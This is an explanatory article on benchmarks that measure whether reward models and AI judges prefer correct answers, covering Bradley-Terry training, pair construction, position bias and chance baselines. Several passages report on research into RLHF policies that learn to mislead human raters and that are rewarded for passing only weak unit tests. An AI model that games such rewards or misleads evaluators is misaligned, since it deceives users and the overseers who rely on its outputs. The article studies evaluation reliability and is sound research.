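# Benchmarks of Whether Reward Models and AI Judges Prefer the Correct Answer

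## Reward models, AI judges and the need for answers known to be right

Reward models and AI judges are language models that evaluate the answers of other language models. Developers use their judgments to decide which answers a model should learn to give and which of several candidates to show a user. If an evaluator prefers a polished wrong answer to a plain right one, a model trained on its judgments will give polished wrong answers more often. Since 2024 researchers have built benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, to measure how often these evaluators prefer the answer known to be correct.

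### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. Given a prompt *x*, the policy produces a response *y*. A reward model takes both and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), which is higher for better responses. In the usual method, described in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), developers copy an existing language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number, and train the result on human comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, a response that a labeller chose and one that the labeller rejected.

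The labellers never supply scores, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. That rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring strengths from paired contests. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response 1 to response 2 as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. A score of 4.5 means nothing by itself, and scores from two different reward models are not comparable. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

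$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, 0.69 when the scores are level, and 2.13 when the rejected response leads by two. Pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the labellers therefore have the most influence on its parameters. Neither formula includes whether a response is correct. If labellers tend to choose the longer response, a model that rewards length will lower the loss.

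Some models in these benchmarks have no scoring layer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on the comparisons, and researchers compute an implied score from how much more probable a response is under the trained policy than under the starting model.

An AI judge does much the same job as a reward model, but gives its verdict in words. The simplest kind is a general-purpose language model prompted to say which of two responses is better. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also tested a prompt that has the judge write its own answer before comparing the two, judges fine-tuned on preference data or on a stronger model's verdicts, and a system in which several models debate. An AI judge usually reads both responses together, while a reward model scores each one separately. The distinction is becoming less clear, since a judge's preferences can also serve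 as a training reward.

### Where the scores go

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons, train a reward model on them, and then use it to score the policy's answers to a large number of prompts. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far the policy can move in one update. The cycle repeats many times, so the policy has many chances to learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

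Best-of-N selection samples N responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. If one response in sixteen is correct, a perfect reward model would always select it, but a poor one would discard it. Tan and colleagues point out that repeated sampling helps only to the extent that the selector can recognise a right answer among the samples.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks a response against a reference answer or runs it through a test. This reward tracks correctness more closely than human preference does, but only as closely as the test allows. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one policy to write programs and gave it a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest unit tests of each problem.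 A fully correct program had to pass all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. They chose this reward because it resembled how their human evaluators checked code.

For all these uses the basic measurement is pairwise accuracy. Take a set *D* of prompts, each with one response known to be better and one known to be worse, and count how often the better one gets the higher score:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r)\right]$$

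Here *y<sub>c</sub>* is the better response, *y<sub>r</sub>* is the worse one, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give 50%. The margin has no effect, so a lead of a hundredth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten. The result also depends on how the benchmark's makers determine which response is better.

### What a human preference measures

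Early evaluations of reward models relied on human judgements, reusing held-out comparisons from the models' training datasets. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on such sets tops out at around 60 to 70% because the labellers disagree with one another. A more serious problem on hard questions is that labellers can agree on the wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues measured this against known answers. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, with a passage of about 5,000 tokens to consult and a model's argument for one of the answers. They gave ten computing and electronics students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and let them run it. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts. Even so, the readers were wrong on 41 to 43% of the answers and the students on 31%, when random guessing would be wrong on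 about half.

Those figures describe the policy before RLHF. The paper's main claim, that RLHF then made wrong answers more convincing, is in doubt. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable, and that it gave the reward model no passage at all. In the one setting that was rerun, with full passages, a newer model and a few other fixes, training raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%. Nobody repeated the human study. The error rates from before RLHF do not depend on the disputed effect, but they are a rough guide to how people fare with better models, because the answers came from a weak policy that seems often to have been guessing.

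Raters who cannot check an answer respond to its confidence, among other things. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write either assertively or cautiously and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The crowdworkers missed errors that the researchers had found in their own careful annotation, and they missed more of them in the assertive text. In a separate experiment, one group rated overall quality while another marked specific faults. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it far less. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which are not especially demanding material.

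Programmers can also prefer answers that contain errors. In the user study of *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones and preferred the human answer about 65% of the time. But 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. In interviews, participants said they trusted ChatGPT's answers because they were polite, comprehensive and written like a textbook.

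Length is the most persistent influence on which answer people prefer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, analysed votes from a public website where users compare two anonymous models, and found that length had a larger effect than any formatting feature they measured. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, also found a preference for longer answers in some 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Citations that supported the claim beside them were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but irrelevant citations had almost as strong an association (0.273). Both analyses are correlational, and a longer answer may be longer because it explains more. Miroyan and colleagues state that they do not treat the preferred response as the correct one. Many of their prompts have no single correct answer, so votes are a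 sensible measure for them. Votes are a poor substitute for a known correct answer when a voter has only three minutes to judge answers to a competition mathematics problem.

### Putting correctness ahead of style

A benchmark that doesn't rely on votes needs another way to define the better response. Tan and colleagues propose that a judge apply three criteria in strict order: whether a response follows the instructions, whether it is factually and logically correct, and whether its style suits human taste. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true, but it ranks below "Barcelona" because it ignores the question, while "Barcelona" is a wrong attempt to answer it. "Madrid" ranks above both, even if it is stated plainly.

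The top of this order is the easiest part to dispute. In the safety items of Lambert and colleagues, the better response to a dangerous request is a refusal, so following instructions can't always come first. Ranking "Barcelona" above "1+1=2" is also open to question, because a traveller who believes "Barcelona" is worse off than one who ignores "1+1=2". The same ranking might put an honest "I don't know" below a confident wrong guess, if "I don't know" counts as failing to answer, and few developers would want to train a model to have that preference.

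Another difficulty is that the order is strict. Taken literally, it ranks a long and useful explanation with one trivial slip below a terse answer with none. Li and colleagues consider a model that is strong on substance but curt and one that is weaker on substance but beautifully presented. They conclude that the comparison is "not one dimensional", which seems right for a chat assistant.

None of this much weakens the order as a basis for test items. When both responses attempt the same question in the same style and one reaches the wrong result, the first and last criteria don't distinguish them, and hardly anyone would defend choosing the wrong one. The practical problem is finding many such pairs.

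### The first RewardBench

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in March 2024, was the first general benchmark for reward models. Its 2,985 pairs came mostly from existing datasets and were grouped into four main sections. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the open model with the highest overall score in the paper.

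| Section | Pairs | Better response against worse | ArmoRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Mostly a strong model's answer against a weak model's | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly an answer to the prompt against a fluent answer that misses it | 76.8 |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal against harmful help; for harmless prompts that sound alarming, help against refusal | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics or code against faulty versions | 97.3 |

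A fifth section, at half weight, held the older preference datasets. None of the paper's top twenty models averaged much above 75% there.

Only the reasoning section bears on correctness. It contained 447 mathematics problems and 984 code items in six programming languages, and the scoring weighted mathematics and code equally. Accuracies ranged from 35%, well below chance, to just over 97%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the best reward models of mid-2024 could nearly always identify the correct answer.

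There are reasons to doubt that reading. Tan and colleagues think the near-perfect scores probably come from contamination, though they did not test this. The mathematics items were drawn from PRM800K, which was by then common training material for reward models. The mathematics pairs also set human-written solutions against faulty model-written ones, so a reward model could in principle have told them apart by writing style. That shortcut was not available on the code items, where the two versions often differed by only one or two tokens. Some of the 97% probably reflects real skill, though the problems were easy compared with those in later benchmarks.

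Either way, the section could no longer separate good reward models from better ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor built mostly from prompts that had never been public, and models scored on average about 20 points lower on it. Some of that drop comes from the format, since most items have four responses and random guessing scores 25% rather than the 50% expected with pairs. Other groups kept to pairs and made the error in the wrong response harder to spot.

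*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat is sealed in a box with a radioactive atom. Two responses describe the cat, in identical words, as both alive and dead until someone looks. One correctly says that this illustrates quantum superposition, while the other wrongly says that it illustrates quantum entanglement, a link between two particles. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47.

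Pairwise accuracy counts this lead of 0.01 as a success, although under the Bradley-Terry formula it means only a 50.25% chance of preferring the right answer. Liu and colleagues then added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong response. This longer wrong answer scored 4.66, the highest of the three, so best-of-N selection would have returned it.

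## How pairs that differ only in correctness are built

The two short responses about Schrödinger's cat form a hard pair, meaning one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt, built so that the error is difficult to notice. To put this exactly, let *v*(*x*, *y*) equal 1 when response *y* answers prompt *x* correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Every pair must satisfy

$$v(x, y_c) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad v(x, y_r) = 0$$

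In addition, for any surface feature *f*, such as length or the number of headings, the correct response should have the higher value about as often as the incorrect one:

$$P\left[f(y_c) > f(y_r)\right] \approx P\left[f(y_c) < f(y_r)\right]$$

If a feature is more common in either the correct or the incorrect answers, a judge can use it as a shortcut and score above chance while ignoring the content. Nobody can test every feature, so avoiding shortcuts depends largely on how the benchmark's makers produce the pairs.

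The simplest method is to collect answers from several models and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. The correct answers then tend to come from stronger models. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs on legal questions, strong closed-source models wrote a larger share of the preferred responses, and mid-sized models wrote more of the rejected ones. If a strong model wrote the correct response in 80% of a benchmark's pairs, a judge could score 80% by recognising that model's style alone. Tan and colleagues add that a weak model's errors are often easy to spot, and that AI judges tend to favour text from their own model.

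### Sampling one model until it gives both answers

Tan and colleagues built each JudgeBench pair by same-model sampling, in which one model answers a question repeatedly until it has given both a correct and an incorrect answer.

The researchers began with existing datasets that come with an answer key or a test program. For knowledge questions, they drew 100 per discipline, or 1,400 in all, from MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. Logic puzzles and competition mathematics came from LiveBench, and programming contest problems came from LiveCodeBench. Both collections are designed to keep their questions out of models' training data.

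GPT-4o then answered each question several times. The paper mentions 7,000 responses to the MMLU-Pro questions, which works out at five per question. An automatic checker graded every response, and the researchers dropped any question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. This left 347 of the 1,400 knowledge questions.

This filter selects for a particular kind of question. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and its *k* attempts are independent, the chance that they include both outcomes is

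$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

The chance that five attempts include both a right and a wrong answer is 94% for a question the model gets right half the time, 41% for one it gets right 90% of the time, and only 5% for one it gets right 99% of the time. The questions that are kept are therefore mostly ones GPT-4o answers inconsistently. Tan and colleagues expected that a model that can't answer a question consistently would also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

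Automatic checkers can reject a correct answer for its format. The MMLU-Pro prompt told GPT-4o to finish by writing its chosen letter five times. One response picked the right jaw muscle, option I, but ended with "IIIIi", and the checker marked it wrong. A pair built on that response would have contained two correct answers, and a judge could have been scored as correct for noticing the typo. The researchers therefore gave GPT-4o-mini the correct answers, had it grade the MMLU-Pro and LiveBench responses again, and discarded any response on which it disagreed with the checker. The two agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro responses.

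The result was 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge (11 from each discipline), 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. An appendix lists 46 mathematics pairs, but only 56 brings the total to 350. The correct responses average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561. Because the set is small, Tan and colleagues also tried a version of the knowledge section with 770 pairs. Scores changed by up to about four points, but the ranking of the six judges they tested stayed the same.

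### The bias against the generating model

Using one model keeps the style constant, but it also means that every wrong answer in JudgeBench is a mistake GPT-4o has made. A GPT-4o judge is likely to miss more of these mistakes than an equally able judge from another family. Tan and colleagues tested this by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate a second set of 270 pairs, with 154 on knowledge, 51 on reasoning, 34 on mathematics and 31 on coding. The table gives each model's accuracy as a judge on both sets, with contradictory verdicts counted as errors.

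| Judge | Pairs from GPT-4o (%) | Pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 |

Claude's pairs were harder in general, which Tan and colleagues attribute to Claude being the stronger model. GPT-4o may therefore be at a disadvantage on its own pairs even though it scored slightly better on them than on Claude's. The gap between the two judges is a better guide. Claude led by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs but trailed by 9.1 on its own. If each judge loses some points on its own pairs, the two losses add up to about 17 points, though we can't tell from these four scores how they divide. Either way, JudgeBench understates GPT-4o relative to its rivals. For judges that generated neither set, the gaps between models were similar on both.

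Another weakness of the method is that a right final answer can come from bad reasoning. JudgeBench prompted GPT-4o to take its best guess if it couldn't work out the answer. If GPT-4o guesses blindly among ten options, it is right 10% of the time, and by the formula above the question has a 41% chance of passing the filter. In some of the knowledge pairs, the "correct" response may therefore be a poor argument that happened to end on the right letter, and a judge that couldn't answer the question itself would have little reason to prefer it.

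### The same method in RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations

For the mathematics and code pairs in RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each prompt several times and graded the responses with answer keys or unit tests. Of 984 code prompts, 228 gave a usable pair. For mathematics, the paper reports 529 items from 447 prompts, so either some prompts produced more than one pair or one of the counts is wrong. Correct and incorrect responses are also similar in length. In GPT-4o's original format, both average 720 tokens for mathematics, while for code the correct programs average 664 tokens and the incorrect ones 658.

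Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used same-model sampling on a larger scale. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has one part based on human votes and another based on correctness. For the correctness part they took prompts from five existing tests:

- MMLU-Pro, for general knowledge
- MATH, for mathematics
- GPQA, for science
- MBPP-Plus, for programming
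- IFEval, for following instructions that a program can check

Four models generated the responses: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered up to 500 prompts from each test, 32 times per prompt.

With 32 attempts per prompt, requiring both a correct and an incorrect response would be a weak filter, because even a question that a model gets right 99% of the time has a 27% chance of producing at least one error. Frick and colleagues therefore also dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, except in tests with very few answer options. They wanted to exclude lucky guesses backed by nonsensical reasoning and questions that were too easy. The drawback is that this filter also removes prompts on which, say, one response in sixteen is correct, where a good selector would be most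 useful.

The final set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses. A reward model can score all 32 responses to a prompt, while AI judges compare five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. All the responses to a prompt come from the same model, but the set uses four models in total, so a bias against any one of them affects only about a quarter of the data.

These results also show that same-model sampling doesn't always remove length as a shortcut. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that favours the longer response. It scored between 48% and 52% on four of the tests, close to chance, but only 31% on the programming test. Preferring the shorter program would score close to 69%, and only one of the 15 judges and reward models in the same comparison did better. Perhaps models tend to write more code when they struggle with a programming problem. JudgeBench's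 average lengths are nearly equal across all 350 pairs, but its 42 coding pairs could still have a similar imbalance.

### Putting the error in on purpose

Sampling requires an answer key or a program that can grade thousands of responses, and most factual questions in ordinary chat have neither. Error injection avoids this problem by having a model deliberately write a response that contains a mistake. The benchmark's makers then know which response should be wrong, and often what kind of mistake it contains. They still have to make sure that the mistake is there and that the other response has none.

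Liu and colleagues used injection for the chat section of RM-Bench. They started from AlpacaEval, an established set of chat prompts, and removed 286 prompts unrelated to facts about the world, leaving 519. GPT-4o wrote a response to each prompt and then a version of that response with factual errors. The researchers kept a prompt only if human annotators confirmed that the first response was accurate and the second contained an error. Most of the 519 prompts failed these checks. The paper's text gives the number that passed as 183, but its table of statistics lists 129. The lower figure seems to describe the benchmark in use, because it brings the four sections of RM-Bench to 1,327 prompts, the total that Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) list in *PRIMEAPE*.

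Injection affected the length as well. In GPT-4o's original format the wrong chat responses average 489 tokens and the correct ones 423, whereas the sampled mathematics responses have equal averages. This makes the chat section harder for a reward model that likes long answers and easier for one that has learned to distrust them. (Liu and colleagues also rewrote every response in two other styles, for a separate test of style bias.)

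Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated nearly the whole process in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. Their benchmark, JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, takes questions with known answers from six sources, ranging from medical exams to grade-school arithmetic. GPT-4o expands each correct answer into an explanation of three to five sentences, then writes a flawed counterpart with one of four kinds of error: an invented fact, a reversed logical step, an overstated claim, or a missing qualification. A second GPT-4o call rates the flaw's subtlety out of 5. If the rating is below 4, GPT-4o tries again, up to three times. This produced 2,092 items with an average subtlety rating of 3.82.

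The items turned out to be easy for most of the seven judges, which exceeded 90% on most measures. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated a comparison set with the same subtlety ratings, accuracy fell by up to 40 points. The difficulty of an injected error therefore depends heavily on which model writes it, and a model's own subtlety rating predicts that difficulty poorly.

A program can inject errors without using a language model. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a program made fixed text edits to 720 correct mathematics solutions to test whether judges read the reasoning or only the final answer. Each wrong number was one or two away from the right one, had two digits swapped, or had a single digit changed. These edits have no writing style for a judge to recognise, but they may leave a different clue, because an altered number can contradict the steps around it, while a model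 that makes a real mistake usually uses the wrong number in later steps.

### Flaws in whole conversations and long documents

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends injection to conversations about a reference document from machine learning, biomedicine or finance. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same document and puts a single flaw into one turn of one of them. Some of the seven kinds of flaw concern correctness, such as contradicting an earlier statement or inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain. Others concern helpfulness, such as needless refusal or a muddled structure.

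Tang and colleagues generate the two conversations separately, because a judge could find the flaw in otherwise identical texts by comparing them line by line. They steer both conversations into the same difficult situation. When the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in both conversations asks something that the document can't answer, and the assistant in the good one says that the document doesn't answer it. The instructions to the generator forbid giveaway phrases such as "stepping outside the scope for a moment".

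GPT-5.5 is then given the intended labels and checks that the plan for each conversation makes sense, that the flaw appears only in the declared turn, and that the document supports every other factual claim. Of 1,200 generated pairs, 821 passed. The researchers removed another 118 on which all 21 judges had the same result, since those pairs can't help to rank the judges. They read 120 of the remaining 703 and found 17, or 14%, that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Most of these were among the pairs the judges had found hardest. The researchers removed the 17 and also the hardest 5% of pairs, which left 652. They acknowledge a trade-off, because the hardest pairs are also the best at separating strong judges.

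In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of more than 100,000 annotated instances from medical, legal and academic-review settings. The labels record violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, groundedness, fairness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the first three bear on whether an answer is right. Zhao and colleagues report that leading judges have difficulty finding subtle reasoning errors in long contexts. With labels like these, a developer can see which kind of error a judge misses, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

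### How RewardBench 2 combines the methods

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished questions that people had asked AI models. Malik and colleagues obtained these from the WildChat project and used them with the people's consent. The researchers checked that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 widely used evaluations. They kept 1,865 of about 3,000 initial prompts, in six domains.

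| Domain | Prompts | How the wrong responses arise | How the researchers label responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural errors, and errors made on instruction | Two language models judge accuracy separately and must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Natural failures to obey a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checks the rule |
| Math | 183 | Natural errors | Majority vote among responses, then a manual check of every item |
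| Safety | 450 | Natural and induced failures to comply or refuse as appropriate | GPT-4o applies written rubrics, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | The model answers a slightly altered prompt | The method of generation sets the label |
| Ties | 102 | The model writes wrong answers to a question that has several right ones | Manual check |

For most prompts, one of the four responses is correct. In the Ties domain, a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers, and a good reward model should rank all of them above every wrong one.

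Only the factuality and math domains test whether an answer is true in the ordinary sense, and together they make up 35% of the prompts. People checked every math item, but two language models produced the factuality labels, which the researchers only spot-checked. If both models make the same factual error, the benchmark will penalise a judge that prefers the correct answer. The responses come from 20 models and some human writers, so the benchmark controls style less tightly than JudgeBench does, but it covers a much wider range of prompts and mistakes.

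### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

Frick and colleagues object in principle to injecting errors, because an injected mistake may look different from one a model makes on its own, and reward models have to deal with the second kind in training. The objection is plausible, but it matters only if judges that catch one kind of mistake tend to miss the other.

The most direct evidence comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They studied the mistakes that small models make in four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and wrote a program to imitate them, for example by dropping a carry or changing a digit. They then took 100 real multiplication errors from each model and ran the program 10,000 times at the same point in the calculation.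 It reproduced between 95% and 99% of the errors exactly.

Wu and colleagues then trained the models on worked solutions, a fifth of which contained injected errors followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. The models learned to flag injected errors, but most did far worse on natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones, while Qwen2.5 recognised 100% and 78%. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context in a way that the program used to inject errors did not capture, even though it produced the same wrong numbers.

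This shows that skill at finding injected errors doesn't have to carry over to natural ones. It is weaker evidence about benchmarks, for two reasons. The models had trained on the injected errors and may have learned patterns in how the program makes them, which an ordinary judge has had no chance to do. The natural errors also came from versions of the same models without that training, so the models were in effect checking their own mistakes. The researchers also tried prompting language models to write the errors, but in these early experiments the models often announced that they were making a mistake or made one that looked unnatural. RankJudge's ban on giveaway phrases addresses the announcements.

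The model that generated the pairs is at a disadvantage when judging them on JudgeBench but has an advantage on RankJudge. GPT-5.5 ranks second among RankJudge's 21 judges on its own pairs, but when Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 generate the pairs instead, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. A likely explanation is that a natural error comes from a misunderstanding that the model still has when it judges, whereas it can recognise a flaw it wrote on request. GPT-5.5 may also have benefited from checking the pairs, because it discarded those whose flaw it couldn't confirm. Writing the flaws doesn't always give a model an advantage. GPT-4o came sixth of seven as a judge of the flaws it had written for Li and colleagues, and in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 was no better than other models at finding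 the errors it had put into medical reports.

Injected errors also seem to be less varied than natural ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared faulty programs written by a language model with programs by real students. Annotators took 84% of the model's programs for human work and rated its errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 against 3.78). But two types of fault, wrong conditions and wrong boundaries, made up 68% of the model's errors, while 28% of the students' programs had errors that fitted no standard type. Because the comparison is with students, it is only indirect evidence about the mistakes language models make naturally. It does show that annotators who check items one at a time, as those for RM-Bench did, can approve every error in a set that is too narrow overall.

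The choice of error types matters because judges are much better at finding some than others. The radiology judges found most of the false findings the researchers had injected, but undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro make a harder set of 139 items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on this set, scoring 76% overall but only 37% on the 30 items where the flaw was an omission. It would probably score considerably higher on a benchmark with few omissions.

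Existing benchmarks make it hard to compare how well judges detect injected and natural errors, because the questions differ too. The judges that mostly exceeded 90% on JUDGEREVA-STANDARD scored between 36% and 87% on JudgeBench when they had to be right in both presentation orders. But some of that difference may come from the questions, since grade-school arithmetic is easier than competition mathematics. A fair test would give judges the same questions twice, once with a natural error and once with an injected one. It could start with the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, which contains both kinds of error.

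## Scoring formats and the score a guesser would get

A judge that scores 50% on a benchmark may be guessing or doing much better than guessing, depending on how the benchmark counts verdicts. The chance baseline is the score a judge with no information about correctness would get under a given scoring rule. Some rules have several baselines because different ways of guessing earn different scores.

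When a judge sees each pair once, flipping a coin scores 50% on average. Always picking the first response does too, as long as the correct response comes first about half the time. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested both strategies on four sets of pairs, including RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and each scored 50.0% on all four.

### Scoring both presentation orders

Showing each pair in only one order leaves room for position bias, the tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat responses. They showed every pair in both orders and counted how often the response shown first won, which would be 50% of the time without position bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2.

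To deal with this, Tan and colleagues run each JudgeBench pair twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. A judge gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or if it picks it once and calls a tie once. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as errors. This score is called order-consistent accuracy. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses a slightly stricter version, which requires the right choice in both orders, and describes it as standard practice. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) calls the same measure "pair accuracy" and reports it next to ordinary accuracy on one random order.

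Suppose that a guesser picks the correct response with probability *c* in each trial and calls a tie with probability *t*. If its two trials are independent, its expected score under the JudgeBench rule is

$$c^2 + 2ct$$

The first term covers two correct choices, and the second covers one correct choice and one tie. A guesser that flips a coin has *c* = 1/2 and *t* = 0, which gives 25%. A guesser that chooses at random among the two responses and a tie has *c* = *t* = 1/3, which gives 1/9 + 2/9, or one third, the highest score that any mix of ties and coin flips can get.

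Guessers whose two verdicts depend on each other can score very differently. One that always picks the response shown first contradicts itself on every pair and scores 0%. One that ignores order, for example by picking the response with more commas, never contradicts itself and scores 50% if comma count is unrelated to correctness.

| Way of guessing | One order (%) | JudgeBench rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
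| Always name the response in first place | 50 | 0 |
| Flip a coin in each trial | 50 | 25 |
| Choose at random among A, B and tie | 33 | 33 |
| Follow an irrelevant feature of the text | 50 | 50 |

### Reading GPT-4o's 50.86%

The best-known JudgeBench result is GPT-4o's score of 50.86% with a basic prompt, which asks for the better response without an explanation and offers no tie option. Tan and colleagues describe this as "no better than random guessing". That is true only of a guesser that never contradicts itself, since one that flipped a coin for each judgment would score about half as much.

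How much GPT-4o knew depends on what happened on the pairs it failed. Let *s* be order-consistent accuracy and *d* the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts. Each contradiction contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so without ties the accuracy in a single order, averaged over the two orders, is

$$a = s + \frac{d}{2}$$

If GPT-4o never contradicted itself, *a* is also 50.86%, and it was at chance. If all its failures were contradictions, *d* is 49.14% and *a* is about 75%. If the trials were independent and accuracy were the same on every pair, *a* would be the square root of 0.5086, or about 71%. Real pairs differ in difficulty, which lowers that estimate, because a judge that is reliable on some pairs and unreliable on others gets both trials right more often than its average accuracy suggests.

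The score alone doesn't show where in this range GPT-4o was. Norman and colleagues later gave it each JudgeBench pair once, with a different prompt, and it was right on 66.7%. That is too far above 50% to be luck, so its verdicts evidently carried some information about which response was correct. GPT-4o was still a poor judge, because it got a third of the pairs wrong.

In the same study, GPT-4o-mini got 67.6% of the pairs right in one order and changed its verdict on 38.0% when the order was reversed. These figures allow a rough check of the formula, which gives an order-consistent accuracy of about 48.6%, close to the 50.00% that Tan and colleagues had measured with another prompt.

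### What contradictory verdicts reveal

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *J4R* that judges contradict themselves more often as tasks get harder, which they interpret as random guessing. Guessing is probably part of the cause, but a judge that always picks the first response would contradict itself on every pair when the order is swapped, while one that guesses at random would do so on only half.

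Some contradictions would occur even without a swap. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed about 14% of their verdicts when they saw identical prompts again. A minority of questions produced most of these changes, and the median rate across questions was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges ran at temperature 1, which makes a model choose its words with some randomness. Tan and colleagues used temperature 0 for nearly all judges, which removes most of this noise.

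Judges can also fail by choosing the wrong answer in both orders. Skywork's 8B critic, an AI judge fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, was right in both orders on 187 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, contradicted itself on 66, and was wrong in both orders on 97. If the 66 contradictions came from random guessing, the critic should also have guessed the same answer twice on about 66 other pairs, half of them right and half wrong. Guessing would then explain about 33 of the 97 pairs it got wrong in both orders. On the other 64 or so, the critic seems to have had a stable preference for the wrong answer, which no correction for position would fix.

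A judge's consistency also has a chance baseline. Without ties, a judge that guesses at random prefers the same response in both orders half the time. With a tie option, a judge that picks each of the three verdicts equally often is consistent only a third of the time. *mimeo* (2026) makes this point about its own judges and reports their consistency without comparing it with 50%.

### Ties and PandaLM's 13.14%

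PandaLM, a judge fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B on human preferences, scored 13.14% on JudgeBench. This looks much worse than guessing, probably because PandaLM rarely chose a response rather than because it preferred wrong answers. Over 700 trials, it called a tie 479 times, gave an unreadable verdict 62 times, and chose a response only 159 times. Even if all 159 choices had been correct and had fallen on different pairs, it could have scored no more than 45%.

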